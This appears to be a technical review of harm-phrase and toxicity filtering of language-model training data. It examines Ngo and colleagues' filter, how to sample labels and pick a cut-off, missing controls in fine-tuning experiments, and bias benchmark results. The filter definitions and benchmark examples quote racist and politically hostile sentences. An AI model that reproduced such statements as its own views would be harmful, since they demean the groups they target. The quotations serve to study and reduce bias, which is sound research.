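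Ngo and colleagues warn that someone could also cause such a shift on purpose. They cite *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), which examines how government censorship affects language technology through its training text. China blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia, which shrank that site's audience and strengthened Baidu Baike, a domestic encyclopedia subject to censorship. Researchers then increasingly used Baidu Baike to develop Chinese language models.

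A harm-phrase filter would make this kind of censorship easier, since a censor would only have to write a few sentences stating the opposition's views. Low precision would hardly matter to a censor who doesn't mind losing neutral text on the same subject. Users of the finished model would have no direct way to see what was missing. Publishing the harm phrases, the cut-off and a random sample of the removed documents would let outsiders check what the filter removed.

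Developers can test the filter for a political lean too. They can record the political leaning of each harmless document in their labelled sample, then compare how often the filter removes left-leaning and right-leaning ones. They can also score the documents with a mirror-image phrase, such as "Conservatives are anti-American", to see whether the filter treats similar rhetoric from the other side the same way.

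### Deciding how many mistakes to accept

Lowering the cut-off removes more harmful documents but also more harmless ones, so no cut-off can both maximise the removal of undesirable text and minimise the loss of other text, which is how Ngo and colleagues describe theirs. The developer has to decide how many harmless documents it is worth losing to remove one harmful document.

Some pretraining researchers accept losing a large share of their data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) deliberately favoured recall over precision when removing text about AI, in order to study how such text affects a model's behaviour. Its keyword filter flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with other documents from the corpus. The resulting models performed about as well as the others on tests of general ability, but the researchers consider the method too crude for production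 models. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* filtered out dangerous biological knowledge with a blocklist that removed about 10 percent of the training data. This did little harm on most benchmarks, and the developers came to see removing too little as the more common problem.

Neither project was about social bias, and both had enough text to replace or do without a tenth of it. A fine-tuning set is often small and may contain only a few examples of an important skill, so losing a tenth of it could do more damage. General benchmarks might also not detect the loss of counterspeech or of one side's political opinions.

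### A procedure for a new dataset

Ngo and colleagues say that developers should always have people evaluate the results before using the filter. A good recent model for this work comes from a different filtering problem. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, tested rules for removing maths problems from training data when they matched problems in a benchmark. Adapted to biased text, the procedure has six steps:

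1. **Define the labels and set a target.** A possible target is that at least half of the removed documents must be harmful. The labels should separate a document's subject from its intent, as *Towards Safer Pretraining* does by dividing harmful web pages into "Topical" and "Toxic". Political opinion, expository text and counterspeech each need their own label.
2. **Sample from both sides of the cut-off.** Divide the documents into bands by score and draw a random sample from each band, including the lowest.
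3. **Label blind.** Two people label each document without seeing its score or each other's answers, and a third settles the disagreements.
4. **Estimate precision and recall.** Weight the results from each band by the number of documents in it, then calculate both measures for each possible cut-off.
5. **Adjust.** Choose the cut-off that removes the most harmful text while meeting the target. If none meets it, change the harm phrases or the scoring method.
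6. **Check on new documents.** Label a fresh sample that played no part in choosing the cut-off.

Xin labelled 594 pairs of training and benchmark problems this way. The two reviewers agreed on 89.4 percent of them, and a third pass settled the rest. The target, fixed in advance, was 90 percent precision, with uncertain cases counted as errors. The best of the five similarity cut-offs reached only 21 percent, and Xin reported the failure instead of lowering the target. In a separate check of 59 sampled problems that the loosest cut-off would have removed, 52 were wrongly flagged.

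If several harm phrases feed into one filter, the developer should also calculate precision for each phrase. *CuraWeb* (2026) took a similar approach to the rules for a web-scale pretraining corpus, measuring each rule's precision on sampled data. It dropped five rules that were imprecise or removed too much specialist text, and changed the thresholds of three others. A harm phrase that mostly removes harmless political pages should likewise be dropped or have its threshold changed.

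### How many documents to label

The sample size depends on how common harmful documents are and how precise the estimate has to be. For a share p and a margin of error m, at the usual 95 percent confidence level:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

A developer needs about 820 documents from the removal group to estimate a precision of 9.4 percent to within 2 percentage points. The kept group has a much smaller share of harmful documents, so estimating 0.66 percent to within 0.3 points takes about 2,800 documents. At one minute per document, each reader would need about 60 hours for both samples.

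Even then, the estimate of recall would be rough. A share of 0.66 percent, give or take 0.3, means between 3,500 and 9,200 harmful documents per million remain in the corpus. If the filter removed 3,500 harmful documents per million, recall could be anywhere from 27 to 50 percent. Halving the margin would require labeling four times as many documents, or about 11,200. A developer who labels only a few hundred kept documents can detect a badly failing filter but can't measure recall with any confidence.

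### An example with 10,000 documents

Suppose a developer ranks a fine-tuning set of 10,000 documents by harm score and labels a sample from four bands. The counts are invented.

| Band | Documents | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Next 2% | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Next 7% | 700 | 350 | 14 | 28 |
| Remaining 90% | 9,000 | 1,500 | 6 | 36 |

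An estimated 134 documents are harmful. Removing the top band gives 40 percent precision and 30 percent recall. Removing the top two gives 23 percent precision and 52 percent recall, and removing the top three gives 9.8 percent precision and 73 percent recall.

Extending the cut-off to the second band removes fewer than six other documents for each harmful one. Extending it to the third band catches 28 more harmful documents but also removes 672 others, or 24 for each harmful one. Overall precision makes this last step look better than it is, because it also counts the clear cases at the top of the ranking. When choosing a cut-off, the developer should look at the documents that each change would add to the removal.

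For a set this small, the developer may not need an automatic cut-off. One person could read the 1,000 documents in the top three bands in about 17 hours. Deleting only the ones that the reader judges harmful would keep the 73 percent recall and avoid most of the mistaken removals. The developer would use the score to decide what to read first, and could keep counterspeech in the set.

### Reusing a cut-off

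A cut-off that works on one dataset can fail on another, even with the same scoring model. Xin tested the same similarity cut-offs on two groups of maths problems from different sources. At a cut-off of 0.95, precision was 21 percent in the first group and 82 percent in the second.

One alternative is to set the cut-off relative to the dataset, for example by removing the highest-scoring 3 percent of documents. The patent by Ngo and Frosst covers a threshold set by comparing documents' likelihoods with properties of the unfiltered dataset. A relative cut-off avoids problems with the scale of the scores, but it removes the same share of every dataset, even one that contains nothing harmful. It therefore needs a new labelled sample as much as a fixed cut-off does.

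Adding a second judgement may help more than moving the cut-off. In the second group of maths problems, raising the similarity cut-off from 0.80 to 0.95 increased precision from 16 to 82 percent but cut recall from 99 to 63 percent. Xin also tested a rule that used a language model's verdicts on many of the possible matches. It reached 98 percent on both measures, though recall was measured only on matches the initial search had found. In the first group, the rule's precision fell to 81 percent when uncertain cases counted as errors. Deciding whether two maths problems are the same is probably easier than deciding whether a page is hateful, so a bias filter may gain less from a second judgement. A developer could still use harm-phrase scores to shortlist documents, then have a newer model judge whether each one endorses a harmful view or only discusses it.

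## What the harm-phrase filter did to the models trained on its output

Labelled samples show which documents a filter removes, but not whether removing them changes a model. In 2021, Ngo and colleagues tested this by training language models with 355 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on filtered and unfiltered versions of their corpus. The models trained on filtered text scored lower for toxicity, but gaps in the experiment make it hard to say how much of the difference came from the harm phrases, especially in the fine-tuning arm.

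### The four models

The researchers trained three models from scratch: one on the unfiltered corpus, one on text that had passed the blocklist, and one on text that had passed both the blocklist and the filter for all four harm phrases. Each was trained for 360,000 steps, or about 283 billion tokens. For the fine-tuning arm, they trained the finished blocklist-only model for another 30,000 steps (about 24 billion tokens) on the text that had passed both filters.

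| Model | LAMBADA accuracy | One Billion Word perplexity | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, unfiltered | 67.99% | 41.26 | 0.93 |
| From scratch, blocklist only | 62.19% | 46.68 | 0.88 |
| From scratch, blocklist and all phrases | 67.54% | 43.49 | 0.78 |
| Blocklist-only model, fine-tuned on text filtered with all phrases | 61.89% | 47.65 | 0.80 |

Adding the harm phrases to the blocklist lowered maximum toxicity by 0.10 in training from scratch. Fine-tuning lowered it by 0.08 with a twelfth of the training steps. The fine-tuning result is the most encouraging one for a developer who can't afford to retrain a model from scratch.

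Language ability followed a different pattern. The blocklist-only model did worse than the unfiltered one on both tests. The model trained from scratch with both filters almost matched the unfiltered model on LAMBADA and closed more than half of the perplexity gap between the blocklist-only and unfiltered models. The fine-tuned model did slightly worse on both tests than it had before fine-tuning. Ngo and colleagues describe the overall loss as marginal, which is fair for the model trained from scratch with both filters, but the fine-tuned model was 6.1 percentage points less accurate than the unfiltered model on LAMBADA and its perplexity was 15 percent higher.

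### Results for each harm phrase

The researchers also made versions of the blocklisted text, each filtered with a single phrase. They trained a model from scratch on each version, and separately fine-tuned the blocklist-only model on each version for 30,000 steps.

| Harm phrase | LAMBADA, from scratch | Maximum toxicity, from scratch | LAMBADA, fine-tuned | Maximum toxicity, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
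| None (blocklist only) | 62.19% | 0.88 | n/a | n/a |
| "Working class citizens are getting their jobs taken away by illegal immigrants" | 68.00% | 0.77 | 61.78% | 0.79 |
| "Black people are inferior to white people" | 67.10% | 0.83 | 61.99% | 0.88 |
| "Antifa is anti-American" | 68.82% | 0.84 | 60.42% | 0.85 |
| "Social justice warriors hate the white race" | 69.13% | 0.75 | 61.98% | 0.79 |
| All four | 67.54% | 0.78 | 61.89% | 0.80 |

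Filtering with the most openly racist phrase, about Black people being inferior, had no effect in fine-tuning, and the model stayed at 0.88. One possible reason is the shared cut-off, which removes few documents for a phrase to which the scoring model assigns a low probability in almost any context. Ngo and colleagues don't report how many documents each phrase removed, so this phrase may have selected the wrong documents or too few.

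In both arms, two of the phrases each did slightly better alone than all four did together. At the same cut-off, the combined filter removes everything a single phrase would, plus more. The extra removals don't seem to have helped, although differences of 0.01 to 0.03 are too small to rank the filters.

The gap between the phrases is larger. The ones about jobs and social justice warriors did better than the other two by at least 0.06 in both arms. This is only weak evidence that they work better, because if the phrases made no difference, the same two would still come out on top in both arms one time in six. But it does suggest testing each phrase separately before combining them, since every added phrase also removes some harmless text.

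### Results by length of fine-tuning

For the phrase about jobs, the researchers measured the fine-tuned model at three points:

| Fine-tuning steps | LAMBADA accuracy | One Billion Word perplexity | Maximum toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.19% | 46.68 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 61.92% | 48.09 | 0.87 |
| 20,000 | 62.19% | 48.04 | 0.82 |
| 30,000 | 61.78% | 48.18 | 0.79 |

Toxicity hardly moved in the first 10,000 steps and was still falling at the end, so longer training might have lowered it further. Perplexity rose early and then stayed almost level. Restarting the training of a finished model can cause a jump like this, for instance if the learning rate (the size of each parameter update) is suddenly higher. The researchers don't report the learning rate they used for fine-tuning, so the rise in perplexity may have little to do with the filter.

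The slow start matters for small datasets. A fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples with 500 tokens each contains 5 million tokens. The first 10,000 steps processed nearly 1,600 times as many and lowered maximum toxicity by 0.01. Instruction examples can change a model's behaviour much faster than ordinary web pages do, but the change comes from what the examples teach. Removing a few harmful examples from a small set is unlikely to undo harmful behaviour learned in pretraining, though it can keep the model from learning more from that set.

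### The missing control

Ngo and colleagues did not fine-tune any model for 30,000 steps on blocklisted text without the harm-phrase filter, so some of the drop from 0.88 to 0.80 could come from the extra training itself. Comparing the starting model with two fine-tuned versions, one with the harm-phrase filter and one without, would settle this.

This control is particularly important because, according to the paper, the fine-tuning text was the same text the blocklist-only model had already trained on, minus a few percent of the documents. The filter can explain the drop only if leaving out those few documents made the model partly unlearn its toxic behavior.

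The model trained on text filtered with the phrase that had no effect is a rough substitute for the control. It had the same starting point, the same number of training steps and probably much the same text, yet its maximum toxicity did not fall. If extra training alone lowered toxicity, this model should have improved too. But this is a single run, and nobody outside the company knows how much text the phrase removed.

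An earlier experiment also suggests that the choice of text matters more than the extra training. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, continued pretraining GPT-2 on about 150,000 web documents. Before this, GPT-2's maximum toxicity on harmless prompts was 0.51. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 0.37, while training on toxic ones raised it to 0.69. They also trained a version on a random sample of documents, each labeled toxic or non-toxic. With the non-toxic label in front of every prompt, this version scored 0.49, so more training on mixed text barely helped.

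However, Gehman and colleagues used only the documents at the non-toxic end of their collection, which is a form of low-bias selection. The harm-phrase filter kept more than 96 percent of its corpus, so its effect should be weaker. Strict selection can also reduce fluency more. *DExperts* (2021) tested GPT-2 after further pretraining on non-toxic web text and found that average maximum toxicity fell from 0.527 to 0.428, but the perplexity of its outputs, a measure of fluency, worsened by 23 percent, from 25.45 to 31.21.

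### The unexplained gain in language ability

When trained from scratch, the model that used the phrase-filtered text scored 5.35 percentage points higher on LAMBADA than the model that used the blocklisted text. This is the most puzzling result, because the researchers made the phrase-filtered text just by removing documents from the blocklisted text. Ngo and colleagues take the higher score as a sign that filtering with the harm phrases produced a better corpus, but they don't explain how removing so little text could help so much.

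The results for single phrases make that explanation less likely. Each of the four phrases raised LAMBADA accuracy by 4.9 to 6.9 points, even though they target different subjects and presumably remove different pages. Three of the four models beat the unfiltered one, though one did so by only 0.01 points. This contradicts the paper's statement that models trained on unfiltered text do best on LAMBADA. The unfiltered model and all five phrase-filtered models scored between 67 and 70 percent, so the blocklist-only model looks like the outlier.

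The blocklist-only model's result may simply be due to a bad training run. The researchers report one result for each model, but training the same model twice gives different results because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by training models of five sizes ten times each. Accuracy was generally consistent, but two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, were clear outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their training loss. If something similar happened to the blocklist-only model, its training log would probably show it.

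A smaller experiment by Ngo and colleagues suggests the opposite. Of their two models with 128 million parameters, the one trained on text filtered with the blocklist was again worse, by 2.8 points on LAMBADA. The blocklist itself may therefore make models worse, but then the phrase-filtered models should have been worse too.

A third possibility is that the arms used different blocklists. The paper recommends combining harm phrases with a "narrower blocklist". If a broader one was used to filter the blocklist-only model's training text, the phrase-filtered text would not be a subset of that text. This is a guess, and the paper's description of the single-phrase experiments contradicts it.

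Whatever the cause, it affects the fine-tuning results, because all the fine-tuned models started from the blocklist-only model. If that model was abnormally weak, their failure to regain any quality is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. Starting from the unfiltered model would have been a better test for most developers, since a downloaded model may have been pretrained without such filtering. The shared starting point does rule out random variation in pretraining as a cause of differences between the fine-tuned models.

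### What the toxicity scores can show

To calculate the measure they devised, Gehman and colleagues took the highest rating among 25 continuations of each prompt, then averaged these ratings across prompts. Ngo and colleagues cite this method but don't explain how they reduced their 5,000 ratings per model to one number. Two versions of their paper also describe the prompts differently.

The reported score of 0.93 for the unfiltered model would be surprisingly high for an average over prompts. Even the GPT-2 model that Gehman and colleagues had trained further on toxic text averaged only 0.85 on toxic prompts. The score could instead be the highest rating among the 5,000 outputs. If so, the filtered models' scores of around 0.8 look surprisingly low, because most of the models in Gehman and colleagues' study exceeded 0.9 within 1,000 outputs, even without a prompt.

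If each score does depend on a single output, it also depends heavily on chance. Suppose that, on average, one in every 5,000 of a model's outputs is rated above 0.9. The probability that a sample of 5,000 contains no such output is (1 − 1/5,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Two identical models could easily get quite different scores.

A maximum also doesn't show how often a model is toxic, because a filter might halve the number of toxic outputs without changing the worst one. Gehman and colleagues therefore also reported the probability of at least one toxic output among 25. Ngo and colleagues did not report this probability or any test of stereotypes, such as CrowS-Pairs, so their results cover toxic language but not other kinds of social bias.

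All the ratings came from one classifier, Perspective. Gehman and colleagues compared its ratings with their own judgements and found agreement on 88 percent of 100 web documents but only 80 percent of 100 GPT-2 outputs. The correlation was 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 outputs. Taking the highest rating makes such errors more serious because it tends to select texts that the classifier has overrated.

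Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective can also change how models compare. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) used a recent version of Perspective to rescore the models in HELM, a public comparison of language models, and the ranking changed. The 2021 scores are therefore not comparable with those in later papers.

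### Do the benchmarks reward hateful text?

Ngo and colleagues partly attribute filtered models' worse results on language tests to hateful text in the tests themselves. A model that has rarely seen such text will predict it poorly, so its perplexity rises even if it predicts ordinary language just as well. Relying on these benchmarks could therefore lead developers to favour models that are better at producing hateful text.

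In the One Billion Word Benchmark, 2.3 percent of the test examples contain a word from the blocklist. Some of these are hateful, such as "She told me that Russians hate jews plain and simple," but others are not, such as "Do I look fat in this suicide vest?" The share of hateful examples must therefore be lower than 2.3 percent.

Only 2.3% of the examples contain listed words, which is too little text to explain the perplexity gap between the blocklist-only model (46.68) and the unfiltered one (41.26). That gap is a difference of ln(46.68 / 41.26) = 0.123 in average log-loss per token. If the examples with listed words were of average length and caused the whole difference, their log-loss per token would have to be 0.123 / 0.023 = 5.4 higher under the blocklist-only model. Its perplexity on those examples would then be more than 200 times the unfiltered model's, which isn't believable for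 sentences made up mostly of ordinary words.

The researchers tested their explanation on the two 128-million-parameter models by removing from both benchmarks every example that contained a blocklisted word. If those examples caused the gap, removing them should have closed it.

| Training text | Benchmark | LAMBADA accuracy | One Billion Word perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 48.97% | 73.12 |
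| Blocklisted | Original | 46.15% | 80.44 |
| Unfiltered | Filtered | 48.89% | 85.69 |
| Blocklisted | Filtered | 46.17% | 94.31 |

The model trained on text filtered with a blocklist had 10 percent higher perplexity on both versions of the One Billion Word Benchmark, and its deficit on LAMBADA shrank only from 2.8 to 2.7 points. These results count against the explanation that safer models lose points because benchmarks contain toxic text, though Ngo and colleagues still conclude that this may be the reason.

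Removing the examples raised both models' perplexity by about 17 percent, which should be impossible if the examples were of average length. Even if the unfiltered model had predicted every removed sentence perfectly, deleting 2.3 percent of the text could have raised its perplexity only from 73.12 to about 81. Something else probably changed between the two tests, such as the amount of text removed or the way the researchers calculated perplexity. The LAMBADA results don't have this problem, and they show the same lasting gap.

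### The later critique of the benchmark

*No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo et al., October 2021), which three of the researchers co-wrote, argues that the One Billion Word Benchmark is a poor test of general language ability. The benchmark's sentences come from a 2011 collection of news articles and are shuffled, so readers can't tell whether a hateful sentence was a quotation that the article went on to criticise.

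Among 128-million-parameter models trained on web pages from 2013, 2016 and 2020, those trained on newer pages had worse perplexity on the benchmark, which consists of news from 2011. A good score therefore partly reflects how closely the training text resembles that news. This could also distort a test of the harm-phrase filter. The filter's phrases are mostly political, so it may remove a lot of news and commentary. Perplexity on the benchmark could then rise even if the model were no worse at anything else.

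*One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) provided about a billion words of training text along with the test, so that researchers could compare models trained on the same data. *No News is Good News* recommends returning to that narrower use, which weakens the perplexity results in the filtering paper. It also repeats the argument that the benchmark rewards toxic text, but includes no new test of it.

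### Replication

No one appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Stranisci and Hardmeier do not cite the filtering paper in their survey. An outside team would need to recreate the training data, because the corpus included Cohere's own web scrapes.

The patent contains no independent evidence, and its account of the results differs somewhat from the paper's. Ngo and Frosst say in the patent that the filter preserved performance on standard benchmarks, whereas the results in the paper show a slight decrease. They also describe measuring the relative likelihoods of examples from RealToxicityPrompts, rather than rating text that the models wrote, but they give no figures for that test in the patent's description.

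## Testing whether the filter made the fine-tuned model less biased

Ngo and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment did not include a comparison model fine-tuned on the unfiltered text, and many studies of debiased fine-tuning data also lack this comparison. The comparison matters because fine-tuning on ordinary text can substantially change a bias score by itself.

### The three-way comparison

A proper test needs three models: the original, a copy fine-tuned on the unfiltered text, and a copy fine-tuned on the filtered text with the same settings. The total change in any score then splits into two parts:

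filtered − original = (unfiltered − original) + (filtered − unfiltered)

The difference (unfiltered − original) is the effect of fine-tuning on this kind of text, and (filtered − unfiltered) is the effect of the filter. The filtered and unfiltered sets should be the same size, and a developer can match them by deleting random documents from the unfiltered set. Matching the sizes hardly matters for a filter that removes 3 percent of the text, but it matters a lot for low-bias selection that keeps only 10 percent.

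*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) uses the same control to test whether training on text with language learners' mistakes helps a model cope with them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 8,978 examples, once with clean prompts and once with mistakes added. On test prompts containing mistakes, the original model was 53.9 percent accurate, the model trained on clean prompts 55.1 percent, and the model trained on mistakes 59.0 percent. Of the 5.1-point gain over the original model, 1.2 points came from fine-tuning itself, so comparing only with the original would overstate the benefit of training on mistakes. Fine-tuning also taught both models to stop right after the answer, a change unrelated to the mistakes.

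Görge and colleagues cite six earlier studies that tried to reduce bias by fine-tuning on debiased text. By their account, only two of the six used any baseline besides the original model.

### A test on three recent models

Görge and colleagues ran the three-way comparison for gender bias on Qwen3 0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. To clean the Small Heap dataset, they used their stereotype detector to remove 13,452 of the 509,658 sentences that mentioned a gender, or 2.6 percent. They also replaced words for men with words for women in many of the remaining sentences. They made one version of the cleaned text by simple substitution, which changed 189,667 sentences. For the other, they used a language model to check that each new sentence made sense, and changed 80,279.

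The control was a set of unfiltered gender-related sentences from Small Heap, similar in size to the cleaned sets. Another model was trained on the gender-neutral version of Small Heap.

The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's own parameters and learns a small correction to its large parameter matrices:

W′ = W + (α / r) · BA

W is a frozen matrix, B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W, r is their shared inner dimension, and α sets the strength of the correction. Both r and α were 16. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, LoRA then trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The researchers chose LoRA partly because it preserves more of what a model has already learned. This is normally an advantage, but here the learned material includes the stereotypes.

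The four bias benchmarks were RedditBias, HONEST, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. RedditBias compares how well a model predicts sentences about a disadvantaged group with how well it predicts the same sentences about the majority group. HONEST measures how often a model completes a sentence about a group with a hurtful word. The BBQ column covers questions about gender that can't be answered from the accompanying text. The ideal score is 50 percent for CrowS-Pairs and zero for the other three.

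| Fine-tuning text | HellaSwag | RedditBias | HONEST | CrowS-Pairs | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3 0.6B** | | | | | |
| None (original model) | 37.5% | −1.42 | 0.158 | 52.5% | 0.012 |
| Unfiltered | 37.6% | −1.17 | 0.182 | 51.3% | 0.002 |
| Gender-neutral | 38.0% | −1.00 | 0.132 | 55.0% | 0.196 |
| Cleaned, simple swaps | 37.2% | −1.43 | 0.178 | 56.6% | 0.080 |
| Cleaned, checked swaps | 37.4% | −1.52 | 0.197 | 53.8% | 0.001 |
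| **Llama 3.2 1B** | | | | | |
| None (original model) | 47.7% | −1.24 | 0.208 | 63.8% | 0.112 |
| Unfiltered | 44.5% | −0.80 | 0.146 | 64.4% | 0.065 |
| Gender-neutral | 44.8% | −0.99 | 0.214 | 62.5% | −0.049 |
| Cleaned, simple swaps | 44.3% | −1.20 | 0.148 | 61.3% | 0.059 |
| Cleaned, checked swaps | 44.2% | −1.08 | 0.159 | 61.6% | 0.050 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | |
| None (original model) | 60.0% | −4.75 | 0.147 | 64.1% | 0.112 |
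| Unfiltered | 53.6% | −1.16 | 0.124 | 60.3% | 0.016 |
| Gender-neutral | 54.9% | −1.47 | 0.146 | 64.1% | 0.155 |
| Cleaned, simple swaps | 54.0% | −1.41 | 0.117 | 63.1% | 0.056 |
| Cleaned, checked swaps | 54.6% | −1.55 | 0.121 | 62.5% | 0.077 |

Two Llama models, two cleaned datasets and four bias benchmarks give 16 comparisons. The model fine-tuned on cleaned data was less biased than the original model in all 16, but less biased than the model fine-tuned on unfiltered text in only 6. Without the unfiltered control, a study would have reported that filtering clearly worked.

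Fine-tuning on unfiltered text produced the largest changes. It moved the 8B model's RedditBias score from −4.75 to −1.16 and its BBQ score from 0.112 to 0.016, both closer to zero than fine-tuning on the cleaned text did. It also lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 60.0 to 53.6 percent. The models fine-tuned on cleaned text lost slightly less accuracy, so the loss of general ability came from fine-tuning rather than the cleaning.

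These results are too weak to show that cleaning made the models worse, because most of the differences are small and each comes from a single run. The RedditBias score is a t-value, which has to be further from zero than about 1.96 to be statistically significant. Only the original 8B model's score is, so the gap between −1.16 and −1.55 means very little. All the CrowS-Pairs scores are multiples of 1/320, which suggests that the test used 320 sentence pairs. If so, the 8B model's scores of 60.3 and 62.5 percent differ by seven pairs. The BBQ differences are larger, but the paper gives the same score, 0.1123, for both original Llama models, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

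The lower bias scores after fine-tuning may also partly reflect a loss of general ability, since HellaSwag accuracy fell in both Llama models. A model that predicts language less well has weaker preferences of every kind, including stereotyped ones.

### The occupation test

Görge and colleagues also wrote a simpler test, in which each model completes prompts such as "The nurse is a" and "The engineer is a". There are ten stereotypically female jobs and ten stereotypically male ones, with 100 completions for each. The score is the Demographic Representation score, this time applied to the model's output. With two genders it is just the distance between women's share of the gendered words and 50 percent, so the published scores convert directly into shares. For Llama 3.1 8B they are:

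| Fine-tuning text | Women's share, female jobs | Women's share, male jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71% | 21% | 50 points |
| Unfiltered | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Gender-neutral | 55% | 23% | 32 points |
| Cleaned, simple swaps | 85% | 64% | 21 points |
| Cleaned, checked swaps | 74% | 47% | 27 points |

With checked swaps, the model came close to an even split between men and women for engineers, mechanics and the other stereotypically male jobs. For nurses, secretaries and the other stereotypically female jobs, it leaned further towards women than the unfiltered control did. All three models showed this pattern, which the researchers describe as reduced bias for male stereotypes and over-correction for female ones.

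The gap between the two groups of jobs is a better measure of stereotyping, because it would be zero if the job made no difference. It narrowed from 40 points with unfiltered text to 27 or 21 with cleaned text, so the link between job and gender weakened. The more obvious effect, though, is that the model wrote about women more often whatever the job. The gap also narrowed in the two smaller models, but partly because women's share for female jobs had little room to rise. In Qwen3, that share was already 85 percent with unfiltered text and reached 98 percent with simple swaps.

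This shift almost certainly comes from the swapping, which changed male words to female ones but never the reverse. Removing 2.6 percent of the sentences could hardly have caused it. The experiment didn't include a model trained on text with the stereotypes removed but no words swapped, so it can't show what the filter did by itself. Adding that model would be the most useful extension of the study.

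### Removing toxic sentences before training from scratch

Removing biased text has worked better when done before pretraining. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words of books, subtitles, transcribed speech and other text. The models resemble BERT, a 2018 model that learns by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. Each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 hours for BERT, which made it practical to repeat training on several versions of the corpus.

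Automatic classifiers marked 3.39 percent of the sentences as toxic or hateful. The researchers read a sample of 200 and judged the vast majority to be toxic. They then compared the original corpus with three altered ones:

- **Toxic sentences removed.** Bias fell clearly, and language ability fell slightly.
- **The same number of non-toxic sentences removed.** Language ability fell by a similar amount, but bias fell much less.
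- **Toxic sentences rewritten** by Llama 3.3 70B to be inoffensive. Language ability rose slightly, but bias fell only a little.

The bias measure was the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores. Toxicity classifiers selected the sentences, so the test avoided using the same score for selection and grading.

The size-matched control also helps test whether the filter lowered bias just by making the model worse. This could happen because language ability and bias are correlated, at 0.75 across the 16 standard models Trhlik and colleagues compared. The model trained after random removal lost about as much ability, but its bias did not fall as much, so the loss of ability probably doesn't explain the filter's effect.

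The control does not rule out another explanation. Toxic sentences probably mention women, ethnic groups and religions more often than the average sentence, so removing them may also have removed much of the text from which the model could learn about these groups. Deleting non-toxic sentences that mention the same groups would test this. The researchers report no repeat runs for the toxicity experiment, although they repeated a word-swapping experiment with four random seeds and got consistent results.

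Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the weak result for rewriting may be due to biases introduced by the rewriting model. Another possible reason is that they prompted it to keep each sentence's meaning, so a crude insult about a group could become a polite sentence with the same stereotype. If so, the fine-tuned model learned more from the claims than from the swear words.

### Why the starting point matters

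A model trained from scratch can't learn an association from sentences it never sees, but a model being fine-tuned has usually learned the association already, and leaving sentences out does nothing to reverse that. Görge and colleagues offer this as one reason for their mixed results. They argue that a small dataset without stereotypes may not make a model unlearn them unless the dataset also contains enough examples that contradict them.

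The fine-tuning set had 18.7 million tokens, while Llama 3's developers used about 15 trillion for pretraining, roughly 800,000 times as many. Even after ten passes through the fine-tuning set, the model had processed about 80,000 times as much text in pretraining as in fine-tuning.

The two studies cannot prove this explanation because they used different kinds of model, different filters and different benchmarks, and only one also swapped words. A better test applies the same filter to the same network with and without pretraining. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) did this with RoBERTa.

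The researchers fine-tuned the model to label Wikipedia discussion comments as toxic or harmless, using nearly 130,000 comments that people had labelled. Like Perspective, such classifiers wrongly flag harmless comments that mention certain groups. They removed from the fine-tuning data any comment that mentioned one of 50 identity terms, then checked how false alarms varied between terms.

With pretrained RoBERTa, removing all of these comments left the pattern almost unchanged. The correlation with the original pattern was 0.93, compared with 0.99 after removing only the toxic ones. With an untrained copy of the network, removing all mentions erased the pattern, reducing the correlation to 0.09. The pretrained model even classed the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult, so it didn't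 need to see that usage in the fine-tuning data.

A high correlation shows that the terms kept their relative positions, but the number of false alarms could still have changed. In the same experiment, a 10 percent cut in mentions of a term was associated with a 7.2 percent drop in its false-alarm rate in the pretrained model, so removal may have had some effect. The untrained network was also much less accurate, classifying 67 percent of examples correctly when trained on the full data, compared with 94 percent for the pretrained one.

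The untrained network developed the same bias as the pretrained one even when only a few mentions of a term remained. A filter that finds a third or a half of the harmful documents may therefore reduce bias by much less than a third or a half, even when the model is trained from scratch.

Fine-tuning can still remove habits from pretraining when the new text works against them. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a model further, again with LoRA, to give more varied answers. The share of questions with deep biases, which survive rewording and mostly come from pretraining, fell by 4.5 percentage points, while the share with shallow biases fell by 10.3 points. The researchers conclude that deep biases are harder to remove, but they were also rarer to begin with. If the starting shares were the 10.8 and 25.0 percent reported for Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, both fell by about two-fifths.

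### Bias in the model and bias in its decisions

Steed and colleagues mainly asked whether a less biased pretrained model leads to fairer decisions after fine-tuning. They called the bias of the pretrained model "upstream" and the errors of the finished system "downstream". Besides the toxicity task, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on more than 400,000 online biographies to guess which of 28 occupations a person had. For upstream bias, they measured how strongly the pretrained model linked each occupation with "he" or "she". For downstream bias, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified each occupation from men's and women's biographies.

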